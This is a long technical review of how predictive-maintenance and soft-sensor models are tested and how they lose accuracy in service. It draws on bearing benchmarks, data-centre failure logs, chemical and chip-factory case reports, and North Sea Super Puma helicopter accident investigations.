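Researchers have not settled on what a safe split is, so readers of a "leakage-safe" benchmark still have to check what was kept separate. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2026), propose six fixed tests on the Case Western and Paderborn data that never split a recording between training and testing. They found that some of the tests were almost solved while others remained much harder, and that neural networks' results could depend on their random starting values. One test, however, trains at three motor speeds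 and tests at a fourth on the same Case Western bearings, which would count as leakage by the standard of Vieira and colleagues. Another holds out entire bearings, but only four.

A model that scores 100% in a trial with data leakage and 63% on the first replacement bearing has not degraded. It was never any better at diagnosing new bearings, but nobody had measured that. In maintenance, the low score is easy to mistake for degradation because mechanics routinely replace bearings, and the first poor results might appear months after the model is installed, when the first new bearings go in.

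### Artificial damage and real damage

Using different bearings for training and testing does not help if the damage in the training data is unlike the damage in service. Real faults are rare, so researchers often create artificial ones by drilling a hole or cutting a trench. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues tested how well this works when they published the Paderborn data in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (2016).

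The experiments used 32 ball bearings of one standard size. Six were healthy, and 12 had artificial damage from electrical discharges, a drill or a hand-held electric engraver. The other 14 came from a machine that ran bearings under heavy load with thin oil until damage appeared. Artificial damage tends to have sharp edges and sits in a single spot. The damage from the ageing machine included irregular pits and dents from debris, sometimes in several places.

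The task was to label each four-second recording as healthy, inner-ring damage or outer-ring damage. The researchers trained models on artificial damage and tested them on real damage, then used real damage for both training and testing. The training and test bearings were always different. They tried both vibration and the motor's electric current, which is cheaper to monitor because the motor's controller can already measure it. Tran, Pham and colleagues later repeated both vibration tests with neural networks in *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023). The table shows the best accuracy in each case.

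| Damage in the training data | Vibration, Lessmeier and colleagues | Motor current, Lessmeier and colleagues | Vibration, Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 75.0% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| Real | 98.3% | 93.3% | 91.4% |

Training on artificial damage lowered accuracy by 19 to 32 percentage points. Newer methods did not close the gap. The neural system of 2023 did slightly worse on real damage than the 2016 combination of seven older algorithms. In the tests by Tran and colleagues, the best conventional model did worse still, with an accuracy of only 50.5%.

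The type of error matters more than the total. Of 220 test recordings, the 2016 vibration model correctly labelled all 20 healthy ones and all 100 with inner-ring damage, but it placed 55 of the 100 outer-ring faults on the inner ring. It missed no damage and raised no false alarms, so its errors would not have affected a mechanic who replaces the whole bearing in either case. However, the 20 healthy recordings all came from one bearing, and the training data contained only one other healthy bearing, so the test provides very little evidence about false alarms in a fleet.

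Motor current gave weaker results. The best algorithm using it classified four recordings with inner-ring damage as healthy. Three of the other six algorithms scored 45.5%, the score a model would get by labeling every recording "inner ring".

The loss of accuracy from training on artificial damage is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the training sets differed in more than the type of damage. The artificial-damage set had seven bearings, one of them healthy, while the real-damage set had nine, three of them healthy. The effect also varied by algorithm. With real instead of artificial damage in the training set, a random forest using vibration data improved from 64.1% to 98.3%, but three of the seven algorithms did worse. Lessmeier and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that these models had fitted accidental details of their training data.

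Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce the 98.3% accuracy. Their best AUROC on new Paderborn bearings with real damage was 79.6%. At 90% recall, the model gave false alarms in 24% of cases for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but a model with 98.3% accuracy on this task should have an AUROC far higher than 79.6%.

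Part of the explanation may be that the later test was harder. The 2016 test contained 1,200 predictions, or 20 recordings per bearing in each of ten splits. The researchers made 20 recordings of each bearing at each operating condition, so the test may have covered only one condition. Vieira and colleagues used all four conditions, two extra bearings and shorter segments. Tran and colleagues obtained 91.4% with the original bearings, which supports the older result to some extent, though this was their best figure from many combinations of data scaling and classifier. If the true accuracy with real damage is well below 98%, then using artificial damage lowers accuracy by less than 23 points.

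Even the real damage came from a test rig, where Lessmeier and colleagues ran 108 bearings in the ageing machine and found damage in 18. The damage was mainly fatigue and plastic deformation, two of the six types in the international standard, and did not include others such as wear and corrosion. When the researchers added bearings with damage on both rings, the vibration model's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.3%. They expected it to fall further on industrial machines.

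A model with these weaknesses has them from the day it is installed. If it cannot tell which ring is damaged because the faults in its training data were drilled holes, the problem is more a blind spot than degradation, and retraining it on more drilled holes may not help.

### Disk and job failures in time order

To measure real decay, researchers need a long record of failures, such as those data centres keep, and a model that stays fixed as newer data arrive. In a replay, they train a model on the early part of the record and then have it predict the later part batch by batch, as it would have done in service.

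A random split of the same log lets the model train on data from the future. Suppose an update in June changes how disks report errors. If researchers shuffle the whole year, the training data will include many disks from after June, and the model will handle the new reports well. A model installed in May would have had no such examples. A random split can also put a disk's Monday readings in training and its Tuesday readings in the test, which is the same problem as with the bearings.

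*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) replayed two public logs. One, from the storage company Backblaze, has about seven million samples from 2015 and 19 features, such as the number of damaged sectors a disk has replaced with spares. The other, Google's record of jobs on a computing cluster over 29 days in May 2011, has about 625,000 samples. Its 15 features describe how each job was set up (such as its memory and disk space) and how it behaved (such as how much its processor use varied). A random forest predicted which disks or jobs would fail.

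Lyu and colleagues had already found drift in both logs in *An empirical study of the impact of data splitting decisions* (2021), which dealt with AIOps, the use of AI to run computer systems. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues borrowed their test, which compares two error rates for the same kind of model. The first, e₁, comes from ten-fold cross-validation within one period, where each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test for a model trained on the other nine. The second, e₂, comes from training on that period and predicting the next. With n₁ and n₂ samples and a pooled error rate e, the test computes

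Z = (e₂ − e₁) / √[e(1 − e)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and records drift if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. In other words, it checks whether a score from within a period still holds in the following one.

In disk data divided into one-month periods, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found drift in every batch in most of their runs. They had to shorten the periods to a week to get some batches without drift. Lyu and colleagues had not reported this. The difference may come from how each team scaled the features to a common range. According to Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, the earlier study set the scale using the whole dataset, including later data, while their own used only the earlier period. If so, the earlier study, which was about data splitting, had a mild form of leakage.

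Drift in every month may be less serious than it sounds, because the test is extremely sensitive with this much data. Seven million samples a year is about 580,000 a month, so if the error rate is around 1%, a rise from 1.00% to 1.04% is enough to count as drift. No operator would notice a change of that size or have much reason to care about it. The formula also treats repeated readings from the same disk as if they were independent, so it overstates the certainty of small differences.

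The size of the loss is therefore more informative. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared a model that they never retrained with one that they retrained after every batch. They used this comparison mainly as a baseline for a drift detector that needs no labels. Over 25 batches of disk data, the model that was never retrained averaged an AUROC of 90%, and the retrained model averaged 91%. Over 14 batches of data on computing jobs, the averages were 83% and 87%.

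The disk model lost little performance as it aged. The job model lost more, although its log covered less than a month. One plausible reason is that disks wear out in much the same way from month to month, while the jobs on a cluster depend on what its users choose to run. With only one dataset of each kind, this is only a guess. If it is right, bearings and gearboxes should behave more like disks, at least until someone changes the design or the sensors.

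A difference of four points of AUROC can matter where false alarms are expensive. If the scores of failing and surviving jobs follow bell curves with equal spread, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the surviving jobs, an AUROC of 87% corresponds to a recall of about 23%, and 83% to about 16%. The older model would therefore catch about 30% fewer failures than the newer one. For disks, the same calculation gives a drop in recall from 33% to 30%.

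These figures are averages over all batches, so they do not show whether the old model got steadily worse or had a few bad weeks. They also compare the old model with an updated one rather than with its own original score. If prediction became harder, both models would get worse, but the gap between them could stay small.

An average over a mixed fleet can also hide a drop in performance on one part of it. The Backblaze records cover many drive models, and Hurtado and colleagues note that this causes compatibility problems between the models' data. Suppose a company has just started buying a new drive model that accounts for 5% of failures, and recall is 30% on that model and 90% on the rest. Overall recall would still look healthy at 87%, although the system would miss 70% of the new model's failures.

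### What a replay leaves out

Even so, these logs avoid several of the problems that make model decay hard to detect in gearboxes or helicopters. The first is that failures are rare. If a model's true recall is 90%, the standard error of an estimate is about seven percentage points with 20 failures and about one point with 1,000. A loss of recall that would take many years to detect in a small fleet may show up within months in a large data centre.

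Historical disk logs record failures regardless of what the model predicts, because researchers run the model long after the events. Its alarms did not lead anyone to remove a disk and so censor the outcome, which means researchers can count both its false alarms and its misses. Some outcomes may still be censored because technicians removed disks whose error counts looked bad. If the log lists those disks as failures, any model that uses the same counts will get credit for predicting the technicians' decisions.

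A live system would lose much of this advantage, because censoring would return as soon as operators acted on its alarms. The retrained model would be especially affected, since in the replay it always learned from complete outcomes for recent batches. The 87% for computing jobs may therefore overstate what retraining would achieve in practice.

Replaying historical records also assumes that labels arrive promptly. In *Assessing the maturity of model maintenance techniques for AIOps solutions* (2023), Lyu and colleagues studied retraining a model only when its measured performance falls. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues object that this requires true labels in real time, which engineers would have to keep producing by hand. A replay can supply these labels instantly because the logged events have already happened.

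A replay also leaves out the people who might notice that the model is getting worse. Operators might see disks failing without warning, or they might have stopped reading the alerts months earlier. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues could measure the job model's loss to within a few points, but their data cannot show whether staff at a working data centre would have noticed it.

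## Case reports and surveys from factories, wind farms, railways and vehicle fleets

Staff have a good chance of noticing that a model has got worse if they keep measuring what it predicts. Chemical plants and chip factories often do, because they have to test their products anyway, and they have published some of the clearest field evidence of models losing accuracy. Most of these models estimate product quality rather than forecast breakdowns, but they lose accuracy for reasons familiar from maintenance: equipment wears, technicians replace parts, suppliers change and operators alter settings.

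### What engineers in Japan reported

A soft sensor is a model that estimates something slow or costly to measure from readings that are quick and cheap. For example, a laboratory might analyse a chemical product once a day, while instruments record temperatures and flows every hour. The soft sensor uses these hourly readings to estimate the product's composition between laboratory results, and operators or an automatic controller can act on the estimate. Kano (2023) points out in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* that a plant with a bad estimate may miss defective product or spend too much making the product better than necessary.

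In 2009, a Japanese committee of engineers from companies and universities sent its member companies a questionnaire about process control. Kano and Ogawa published results from it in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*. Of the 19 respondents who rated their use of soft sensors, three applied them as standard, seven applied them without a standard, four used them sometimes and five did not use them. The companies had 439 soft sensors, three-quarters of them on distillation columns. Respondents also named the problems they had with soft sensors.

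| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell because the process changed | 29% |
| Acquiring data took too much time or money | 22% |
| Building the model was a burden | 14% |
| Preparing the data was a burden | 7% |
| Accuracy had been inadequate since installation | 7% |
| Accuracy was inadequate after operating conditions changed | 7% |
| Reliability was hard to evaluate | 7% |
| The benefits did not justify the cost | 7% |

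The process changes in the top row include, for instance, a catalyst losing activity or scale building up inside the equipment. The same temperatures and flows then yield a different product, which is concept drift. A change in operating conditions is closer to covariate shift. Together, these two causes of decline make up 36% of the engineers' answers, about five times the 7% for sensors that had never been accurate enough.

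That ratio probably rests on very few people. Kano and Ogawa give no count of answers, but the percentages fit a total of 14, with four answers in the top row, three in the next, two in the third and one in each of the others. Fourteen is also the number of respondents who used soft sensors. If the total was 14, five engineers complained of decline and one of a sensor that had never worked well. Either way, the percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not show how many of the 439 sensors lost accuracy or how much they lost.

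Kano and Ogawa conclude that maintaining the models is the most important issue. The three rows about the work of building a model add up to 43%, more than the 36% for change. The two complaints overlap, though, because an engineer who has to rebuild a model must acquire and prepare data again. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) use questionnaire results to identify differences between individual machines as a further issue. A model built for one machine can therefore be wrong on another from its first day there, without having decayed.

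Another limitation of the questionnaire is that it counted only soft sensors in use, so it left out those that plants had already abandoned. According to Kano, many Japanese companies adopted soft sensors based on neural networks in the 1990s, but most of these had disappeared by 2009, when only three of the 439 were of this type. One reason was that plants have to run within a narrow range to make good product, and a simple linear model is good enough within that range. The other was that engineers found it a nuisance to keep rebuilding complicated models. A plant can drop a model for this second reason without anybody recording that it failed.

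When a soft sensor disagrees with an analyser, engineers usually blame the soft sensor. Kano and Ogawa warn that the analyser may be at fault, for example because its sampling line is blocked. Adjusting the soft sensor to match a faulty analyser makes the soft sensor worse. At one ethylene plant, engineers dealt with this by combining the soft sensor with statistical monitoring of its inputs and a few simple rules for checking the analyser.

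No row in the table covers false alarms, because a soft sensor produces an estimate rather than an alarm. Kano and Ogawa discuss alarms separately, citing the 1994 explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which injured 26 people. British safety investigators found that the control room had too many alarms and that they were poorly prioritized. These were ordinary plant alarms, not the output of a predictive model, but a model that adds alarms to such a control room could worsen the problem.

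### One soft sensor, replayed and replaced

The best-documented case comes from a Showa Denko chemical plant in Oita, Japan. A soft sensor there estimated the concentration of aromatics, such as benzene and toluene, in the gasoline that the plant produces along with ethylene. The laboratory usually measured this concentration once a day.

Kano and Ogawa describe a replay of 300 days of the plant's data from 2007. The model updated itself every 24 hours, when a new laboratory result came in. Around day 100, a compressor's pressure changed, and the estimates were biased from then on despite the daily updates. A model of this kind adds each new result to what it has already learned, which suits gradual changes such as catalyst ageing but not abrupt ones.

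A just-in-time model instead fits a small new model for each estimate, using the past data that most resemble the present. In the replay, this reduced the root mean square error over the whole period from 1.33 to 0.90. The biased estimates are evidence of a measured decline, but the replay cannot show how soon operators would have reacted to it.

*Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes* (Kim, 2014) describes soft sensors in live use at the same plant. The company's early soft sensors were fixed linear models, and engineers found them burdensome to keep accurate. They already corrected the aromatics sensor for its recent errors, but it was still not accurate enough. The plant therefore burned extra fuel running its cracking furnace hotter than necessary to keep the concentration above its lower limit.

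In 2011 the company replaced the sensor with a just-in-time model. Its database holds the 30 newest laboratory results and a permanent core of 395 results from a full year of operation, to cover conditions that have not occurred recently. In October and November, the error was 30% lower than the old sensor's in May and June. Operating cost fell by about 0.6%, and Kim reports that the system ran stably for more than two years. In 2023, Kano wrote that several of the soft sensors built at that time were still running.

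The follow-up is unusually long but has gaps. Kim compares two-month periods in different seasons, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes in the plant. Kim reports two years of stable operation but publishes no error figures for the later months. Kim also does not say how accurate the old sensor was when it was new. It may always have been mediocre, so the live case cannot count as a measured decline. The daily laboratory results did show the engineers that the sensor was inaccurate.

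Sometimes a change is so large that engineers have to build a new model. The plant then has no reliable estimate until they collect enough data from the new conditions. Kano describes a model of chemical toner quality for which engineers cut the rebuilding time from 40 days to 10 by reusing what they had learned before the change.

### When maintenance changes the data

Chip factories call their soft sensors virtual metrology. A typical model uses an etching machine's sensor data to estimate the dimensions of the features cut into a silicon wafer, because measuring every wafer would take too long. Lin, Hsu and Yu (2014), in *A virtual metrology approach for maintenance compensation to improve yield*, explain that preventive maintenance alters the process. Engineers have trouble noticing the change in time, and the machine may make defective wafers before the next measurement.

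Maintenance models are especially prone to this problem because their alarms lead to repairs. If each repair changes what a healthy machine looks like, a model that works well will keep making its training data out of date.

In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Samsung engineers, measured how much accuracy such models can lose. They replayed two sets of etching data, one with 899 wafers and one with 5,798. They trained each model on the oldest 25% of the wafers, tuned it on the next 5%, and tested it on the following 10% and then on the last 60%, which they had held out. The table gives the root mean square errors. The bottom row, calculated from the published scores, gives the error from predicting the test wafers' average for every wafer.

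| Method | 899 wafers, next 10% | 899 wafers, last 60% | 5,798 wafers, next 10% | 5,798 wafers, last 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 0.17 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Linear model refitted to recent wafers | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Model of Choi and colleagues, updated after every wafer | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The same model without its offset correction | 0.17 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
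| Average of the test wafers | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the smaller dataset, the fixed model's measured error rose more than sevenfold. The decline is less dramatic than it looks. In the earlier test, the model did barely better than predicting the average would have, and its error was small mainly because the wafers hardly varied. Then the wafers' dimensions shifted abruptly, and the model kept predicting values near the old level. Choi and colleagues list maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration among the usual causes of such jumps, but they don't identify the cause of this one.

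On the larger dataset, the fixed model's error hardly changed between the two tests, but the model did worse than the average in both, so it had little accuracy left to lose. It may have decayed before the first test or never have performed well, and the published scores are not enough to tell which. Someone watching only for a rise in error after the first test would have concluded that the model was stable.

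Most of the updating model's improvement came from the offset correction, which keeps a running average of recent errors for each machine and chamber and adds it to the next prediction. Tveten and Stakkeland's remedy for ship motors was similar, but the chip factory can compute its errors from measured dimensions. If wear shifts the dimensions, the correction therefore brings the estimate closer to their actual values instead of hiding the wear.

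This replay, like those of disk and job failures, assumes that the true answer is available immediately after each prediction. Choi and colleagues note that factories usually measure only a sample of wafers. If a factory measured one wafer in 25, the updating model would receive 4% as many corrections, and after an abrupt shift it might make many bad predictions before the first correction arrived. A factory's error would therefore probably be higher than the 0.21 in the replay.

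*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) examines how often to retrain a model that predicts a product's quality from the properties of its raw materials. The researchers, who work at the chemical company Merck, used data from about 1,200 batches of a product for chip factories, made over five years. During that time, a supplier moved production to another site. The materials from the new site were supposed to be equivalent, but they formed a clearly separate cluster in the data.

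The company sets control limits for each property of the product, and Gao and colleagues call a prediction poor if it misses by more than half the distance between the upper and lower limits. A model they never retrained often missed by more than the whole distance. Retraining every 100 batches, or about twice a year at this factory, helped only a little. Retraining every five batches cut out-of-range predictions by about 80% in the paper's main illustration. The benefit looks smaller in its broader benchmark, where poor predictions fell by 25 to 30% after the supplier's move and by 10 to 15% under slow drift.

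Retraining could also do harm. Under slow drift, retraining every 100 batches on only the latest 100 raised some types of error by up to 40% compared with not retraining. Gao and colleagues attribute this instability to which batches happen to fall within the training window.

In the same study, the model followed the general trend of the product's quality, but its predictions caught only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the control limits. The researchers then gave each prediction an interval intended to contain the true value 90% of the time, and flagged a batch if its interval crossed a limit. This caught more than 80% of the bad batches, but it could also flag many good ones. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the control range, so a batch would escape a flag only if its prediction fell in about the middle half of the range. A factory would need to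 know the precision of these flags, as well as their recall, before deciding whether to use the intervals.

### Wind turbines, railways and road vehicles

Operators of turbines and vehicles do not get daily laboratory results, so a decline in model performance is harder to document. The closest thing to a follow-up after a part change in wind turbines is Chesterman's study of three wind farms, which looked for a decline and mostly found none.

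*Predictive Maintenance for Wind Turbine Bearings* by Shakhovska and Campos (2024) discusses putting a model into operation but does not measure its performance in service. The data are daily six-second vibration recordings from one bearing in a two-megawatt turbine, taken over 50 days until a fault in the inner ring led to failure, and they total about five minutes. The researchers report a close fit between their forecasts and the data, and they recommend continuous monitoring because models can degrade. They write that many AI systems are still experimental and few reach production. A good fit to one failing bearing does not show how often the model would raise false alarms on healthy bearings or whether it would predict the next failure.

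None of the studies in this section follows a railway system, so they don't show how well the monitoring of points or wheel bearings has worked in service. Points are the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another, often driven by an electric motor. A new, more efficient motor would draw less current, so stiff points might not trigger an alarm set on motor current. Similarly, a new accelerometer that reads low could hide a worn bearing. To document such a case with points, the railway would have to record how well the monitor worked with the old motor, when the motor was replaced, when somebody noticed the missed alarms and what inspectors found at the points.

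*A Reference Model for Predictive Maintenance Model Development* (Sielaff, Lucke and Wolf, 2024) presents a 48-step guide to building models from road-vehicle fleet data. Experts from four companies and a research institute tried it out on different vehicle components. In a survey afterwards, they reported that the guide sped up development and made coordination easier.

These results are useful to a project manager, but they do not show whether the models predicted failures, since a team can work quickly and smoothly and still produce a bad model. Sielaff and colleagues do include monitoring of the model's behaviour during use. They give no detailed steps for deployment because they found it differed too much between components, and they call for more research on that phase. The companies may have measured their models' accuracy in service, but the published validation does not include it.

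The guide also describes two ways a trial could mislead. Test vehicles can be fitted with extra sensors, while customers' vehicles have only the built-in ones, so a model that needs the extra sensors will not work in the fleet. Engineers must also replace customers' identities with pseudonyms before storing the data. This protects drivers, but if it also breaks the link to workshop records, nobody can check whether a predicted failure happened.

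### Which results get published

In a systematic review of maintenance models, Meitz and colleagues sorted 249 publications by 73 attributes and found that 227 had tested their approach in some way. Of these, 63% used real company data, 35% ran experiments, 30% used simulations and 16% made a comparison with conventional maintenance, and some did more than one. None of these categories shows whether anyone checked the model in service, so we can't tell from the review how many published models anyone followed after installation.

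The 63% of studies that used real data did not necessarily test a model in service. A study counts if it tests a model on monitoring records from a company's machines, which researchers can do in an office years later. Only 108 of the 249 publications covered repair scheduling, although a model in service is of little use until somebody schedules a repair because of it. Meitz and colleagues conclude that research has not gone far beyond detecting anomalies. Dreyfus, Pelissier and colleagues write in *Data-based model maintenance in the era of industry 4.0* (2022) that companies have invested heavily in models but made too little effort to maintain them.

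Publication bias makes the published evidence even less reliable. A company gains little by announcing that its maintenance system did not work, and engineers who have moved to another project have little reason to write up the old one. Suppose companies install 100 models, of which 40 work well and 60 do not. If engineers publish half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, readers will find 20 successes and three failures, an apparent success rate of 87%.

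The size of this selection effect is unknown, but the Oita case shows how it can happen. Showa Denko used just-in-time soft sensors on various processes, and Kim presents two successful applications. The others may have done equally well, but readers cannot tell. Confidentiality also meant that Choi and colleagues could release only anonymous features from their etching data, so outsiders cannot connect the abrupt shift to a specific repair or adjustment.

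There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers who propose a new way to update models need data on which a fixed model does badly. Choi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both compare their methods with a model that nobody updates, and a factory where that model stayed accurate for five years would have given them much less to report. A finding like Chesterman's, that little changed, is easy to leave unpublished. Published work may therefore exaggerate both how well new systems perform and how quickly old ones decay.

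## Accident investigations of helicopters with vibration monitoring

Companies can choose which results of a maintenance system to publish, but government investigators publish their findings after a helicopter crash. Their reports describe what the sensors recorded, how engineers responded and what the broken part looked like under a microscope. Four accidents involving Super Puma helicopters, which carry workers to and from North Sea oil platforms, began when a part broke inside a monitored gearbox.

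| Helicopter | Date | Part that broke | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-REDL | April 2009 | Planet gear | All 16 people aboard died |
| G-REDW | May 2012 | Shaft that drives the oil pumps | Ditched in the sea, all 14 survived |
| G-CHCN | October 2012 | Shaft that drives the oil pumps | Ditched in the sea, all 19 survived |
| LN-OJF | April 2016 | Planet gear | All 13 people aboard died |

G-REDL was an AS332 L2. The others were EC225 LPs, a more powerful model with the same planet gears. Eurocopter, now Airbus Helicopters, made both models. The UK had required vibration monitoring since 1999 on passenger helicopters with more than nine passenger seats.

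### Metal chips and planet gears

A damaged gear or bearing sheds metal into the oil. A magnetic chip detector is a plug with a magnet that catches steel particles from the oil. Many also have two electrical contacts, and a particle that bridges them completes a circuit. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, explain that on G-REDL a particle had to be about 2.3 mm long to bridge the contacts, and had to stay in place for 15 seconds before the monitoring system recorded a warning. Mechanics also removed the plugs at intervals to look for smaller particles.

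In the Super Puma, the planet gears sit in a module at the top of the main gearbox. On an older version, their debris fell with the oil towards a detector in the sump. For the AS332 L2, Eurocopter added a ring of magnets under the planet gears to stop their debris from damaging the gears below. The magnets also kept the debris away from the sump detector, so Eurocopter fitted another detector beside the planet-gear module. Only part of the draining oil flowed past this second detector, so it could miss debris carried by the rest.

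Vibration monitoring has a different problem with these gears, which is that the path of the vibration to the accelerometer keeps changing. Eight planet gears sit around a central sun gear, inside a fixed outer ring. Each spins on its own axis while all eight travel around the sun gear. The accelerometer is on the casing, so each planet gear keeps moving towards it and away again.

The bearings are harder to monitor than the gear teeth. Each planet gear also serves as the outer race of its own bearing, so the rollers run directly on the gear's inner surface. Bearing vibration is weak and fades with distance. The monitoring system's manufacturer warned in its training notes that a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to pick up a useful signal. Gear vibration repeats with each turn of the shaft, so software can average many turns to reduce the noise. This averaging does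 not work for bearings because their vibration is not synchronized with the shaft's rotation.

### A single particle in 2009

On 1 April 2009, the helicopter G-REDL was flying to Aberdeen when one of the planet gears in its gearbox broke up. A piece jammed between the other gears and split the gearbox casing. The main rotor came off about 20 seconds after the oil pressure fell. A fatigue crack had been growing in the gear for at least 36 flight hours and possibly more than 100.

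The vibration data gave no usable warning. One accelerometer covered both stages of planet gears, and the software calculated indicators for each stage as a whole, not for each gear. Jarvis and Sleight found no unusual trend in these indicators. Eurocopter's design office then calculated extra indicators from the raw data, two of which had risen in the final weeks, but its specialists said the rises would not have led them to recommend maintenance. GE Aviation, which had been trying out learned anomaly detection on helicopters in service, applied its method to the G-REDL data. The readings for the failed gear's stage were well within the normal range for the fleet.

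Of the 98 condition indicators for the planet-gear module, 18 had alarm thresholds, and none of those was for a bearing. The missing thresholds made little difference, because a threshold cannot trigger an alarm if the indicator does not change. Some of the indicators for bearing fault patterns might have changed if they had been valid, but the software calculated them with the wrong gear ratios for this module. This error did not affect the indicators of overall vibration level.

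The chip detector did give a warning, but mistakes in handling the data delayed it by a day. On 24 March, the system recorded 667 chip warnings. The helicopter had run its rotors for longer than the ten or so hours of data that the data card held. The card did not close down properly, so the ground computer displayed no alerts, even though its files contained the warnings. Investigators never established why there were so many warnings.

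The next day, after a normal download, engineers saw an alert. They checked the detectors and found nothing. A second download showed 94 more warnings, so an engineer looked again and found a particle measuring 2.9 by 0.8 mm. He did not think it unusual because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same job had left particles in other helicopters.

The engineers were also worried about a vibration trend on another gear, which later proved to be an error in the ground computer. Thinking the problem was complicated, they phoned Eurocopter's vibration specialists. The specialist who answered understood that the particles had come from the lower part of the gearbox and told this to a colleague who knew the gearbox's mechanics. Eurocopter then emailed advice that referred the engineers to a guide for identifying particles. Using the guide, they decided that their particle was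 silver or cadmium plating, which it described as "unimportant", and cancelled their plan to replace the gearbox. The particle was in fact steel from the gear that broke 36 flight hours later.

Identifying the steel correctly might not have saved the helicopter. The manual required only 25 flight hours of close monitoring for such a small amount, and engineers were already checking the detectors each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, but they found nothing more. In 2011, analysts correctly identified a steel particle from another AS332 L2, G-REDN. Engineers monitored its gearbox for 25 hours, found no more particles, and stopped. A routine inspection 87 flight hours after the first discovery found three more particles, and a teardown revealed a planet gear with five damaged areas on its race.

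Two other actions had a better chance of preventing the 2009 accident. The manual also required engineers to open the planet-gear module after finding a particle on its detector and to collect any debris from the ring of magnets. Nobody did this, and Jarvis and Sleight think it might have turned up more particles. Replacing the gearbox as planned would have removed the cracked gear. This would not have cost extra, because the operator leased its gearboxes from Eurocopter at a fixed charge per flight hour.

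### The same kind of gear fails in 2016

The helicopter LN-OJF lost its main rotor near Turøy, Norway, on 29 April 2016. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) again traces the accident to a fatigue crack in a second-stage planet gear. The crack began at a tiny pit in the bearing race, spread beneath the surface and shed only a few particles before it turned towards the gear teeth.

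The main problem in this accident was sensor coverage. The Board concluded that the monitoring systems and maintenance procedures were unlikely to detect a failure that developed in this way. British investigators had recommended adding a cockpit light to the AS332 L2 to warn of chips from the planet-gear module. The EC225 already had this light, but LN-OJF's crew received no warning. The Board did not attribute the accident to a misplaced threshold or a missed download, and it found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed.

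Replacing the gears on a schedule gave no protection either. LN-OJF's gears had flown 1,340 hours, less than a third of their 4,400-hour limit. Few planet gears of this type reached the limit, because mechanics usually rejected them earlier for damage. Airbus Helicopters did not routinely examine the rejected gears to understand that damage. Jarvis and Sleight had criticized this practice in 2011, after the manufacturer found cracks in two older gears in which its laboratory had previously noticed nothing abnormal. The manufacturer had removed one of these gears in 2005, four years before the G-REDL accident. The rejected gears could have supplied labels for a rare and dangerous kind of damage, but nobody was systematically collecting those labels.

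### Five hours of warning in 2012

Vibration monitoring detected the shaft failures on G-REDW and G-CHCN. The shaft carries power up to the planet gears and drives both oil pumps. On each helicopter, a crack started at a corrosion pit about 0.06 mm deep and spread all the way around the shaft, and the pumps stopped.

Each crew switched on an emergency system that should have cooled the gearbox for 30 minutes. In both cases, a warning light soon falsely indicated that the system had failed. The checklist required an immediate landing, so they ditched. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accidents to Eurocopter EC225 LP Super Puma* (2014) explains that the wiring did not match the pressure switches, so the light always came on when a crew used the system. Without the false warning, both helicopters should have been able to reach the nearest airport. The fault had been present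 from the start, and the second crew had even read that the emergency system had worked on G-REDW.

The vibration indicators had risen several hours earlier. As the crack grew, the shaft became less rigid and the bevel gear's teeth meshed differently. Each helicopter's "learned" thresholds were based on the average and spread of its own readings, typically over the last 25 flight hours. An alert required two out of five consecutive readings above the threshold. An amber alert called for closer monitoring and inspections, and a red alert called for maintenance before the next flight.

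| | G-REDW | G-CHCN |
|---|---|---|
| Gear-meshing indicator, amber threshold | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Gear-meshing indicator, red threshold | None | 0.12 |
| Passed amber, flight hours before loss of oil pressure | 4.62 | 4.75 |
| Passed red, flight hours before loss of oil pressure | – | 3.63 |
| Oil-pump indicator, amber threshold | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Passed amber, flight hours before loss of oil pressure | 2.95 | 1.17 |
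| Last download before the accident flight | Same day | Previous day |

A threshold that adapts to recent readings can hide slow wear, but these indicators rose within hours, too quickly for a 25-hour baseline to adjust. The learned thresholds were also much stricter than the fleet-wide maximum, which in May 2012 was 0.6 for an amber alert on either indicator, three to six times the learned values for gear meshing.

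G-REDW's first amber alert appeared in the data downloaded after its last flight on 9 May. The engineer followed the manual's flow chart, which began with the sensor, and found a washer in a condition that might have caused a false reading. He replaced it and released the helicopter. Another engineer, who specialized in vibration data, noted that only two readings were over the limit, too few to establish a trend. The alert could have come from wear or a sensor fault, so checking the sensor first was reasonable.

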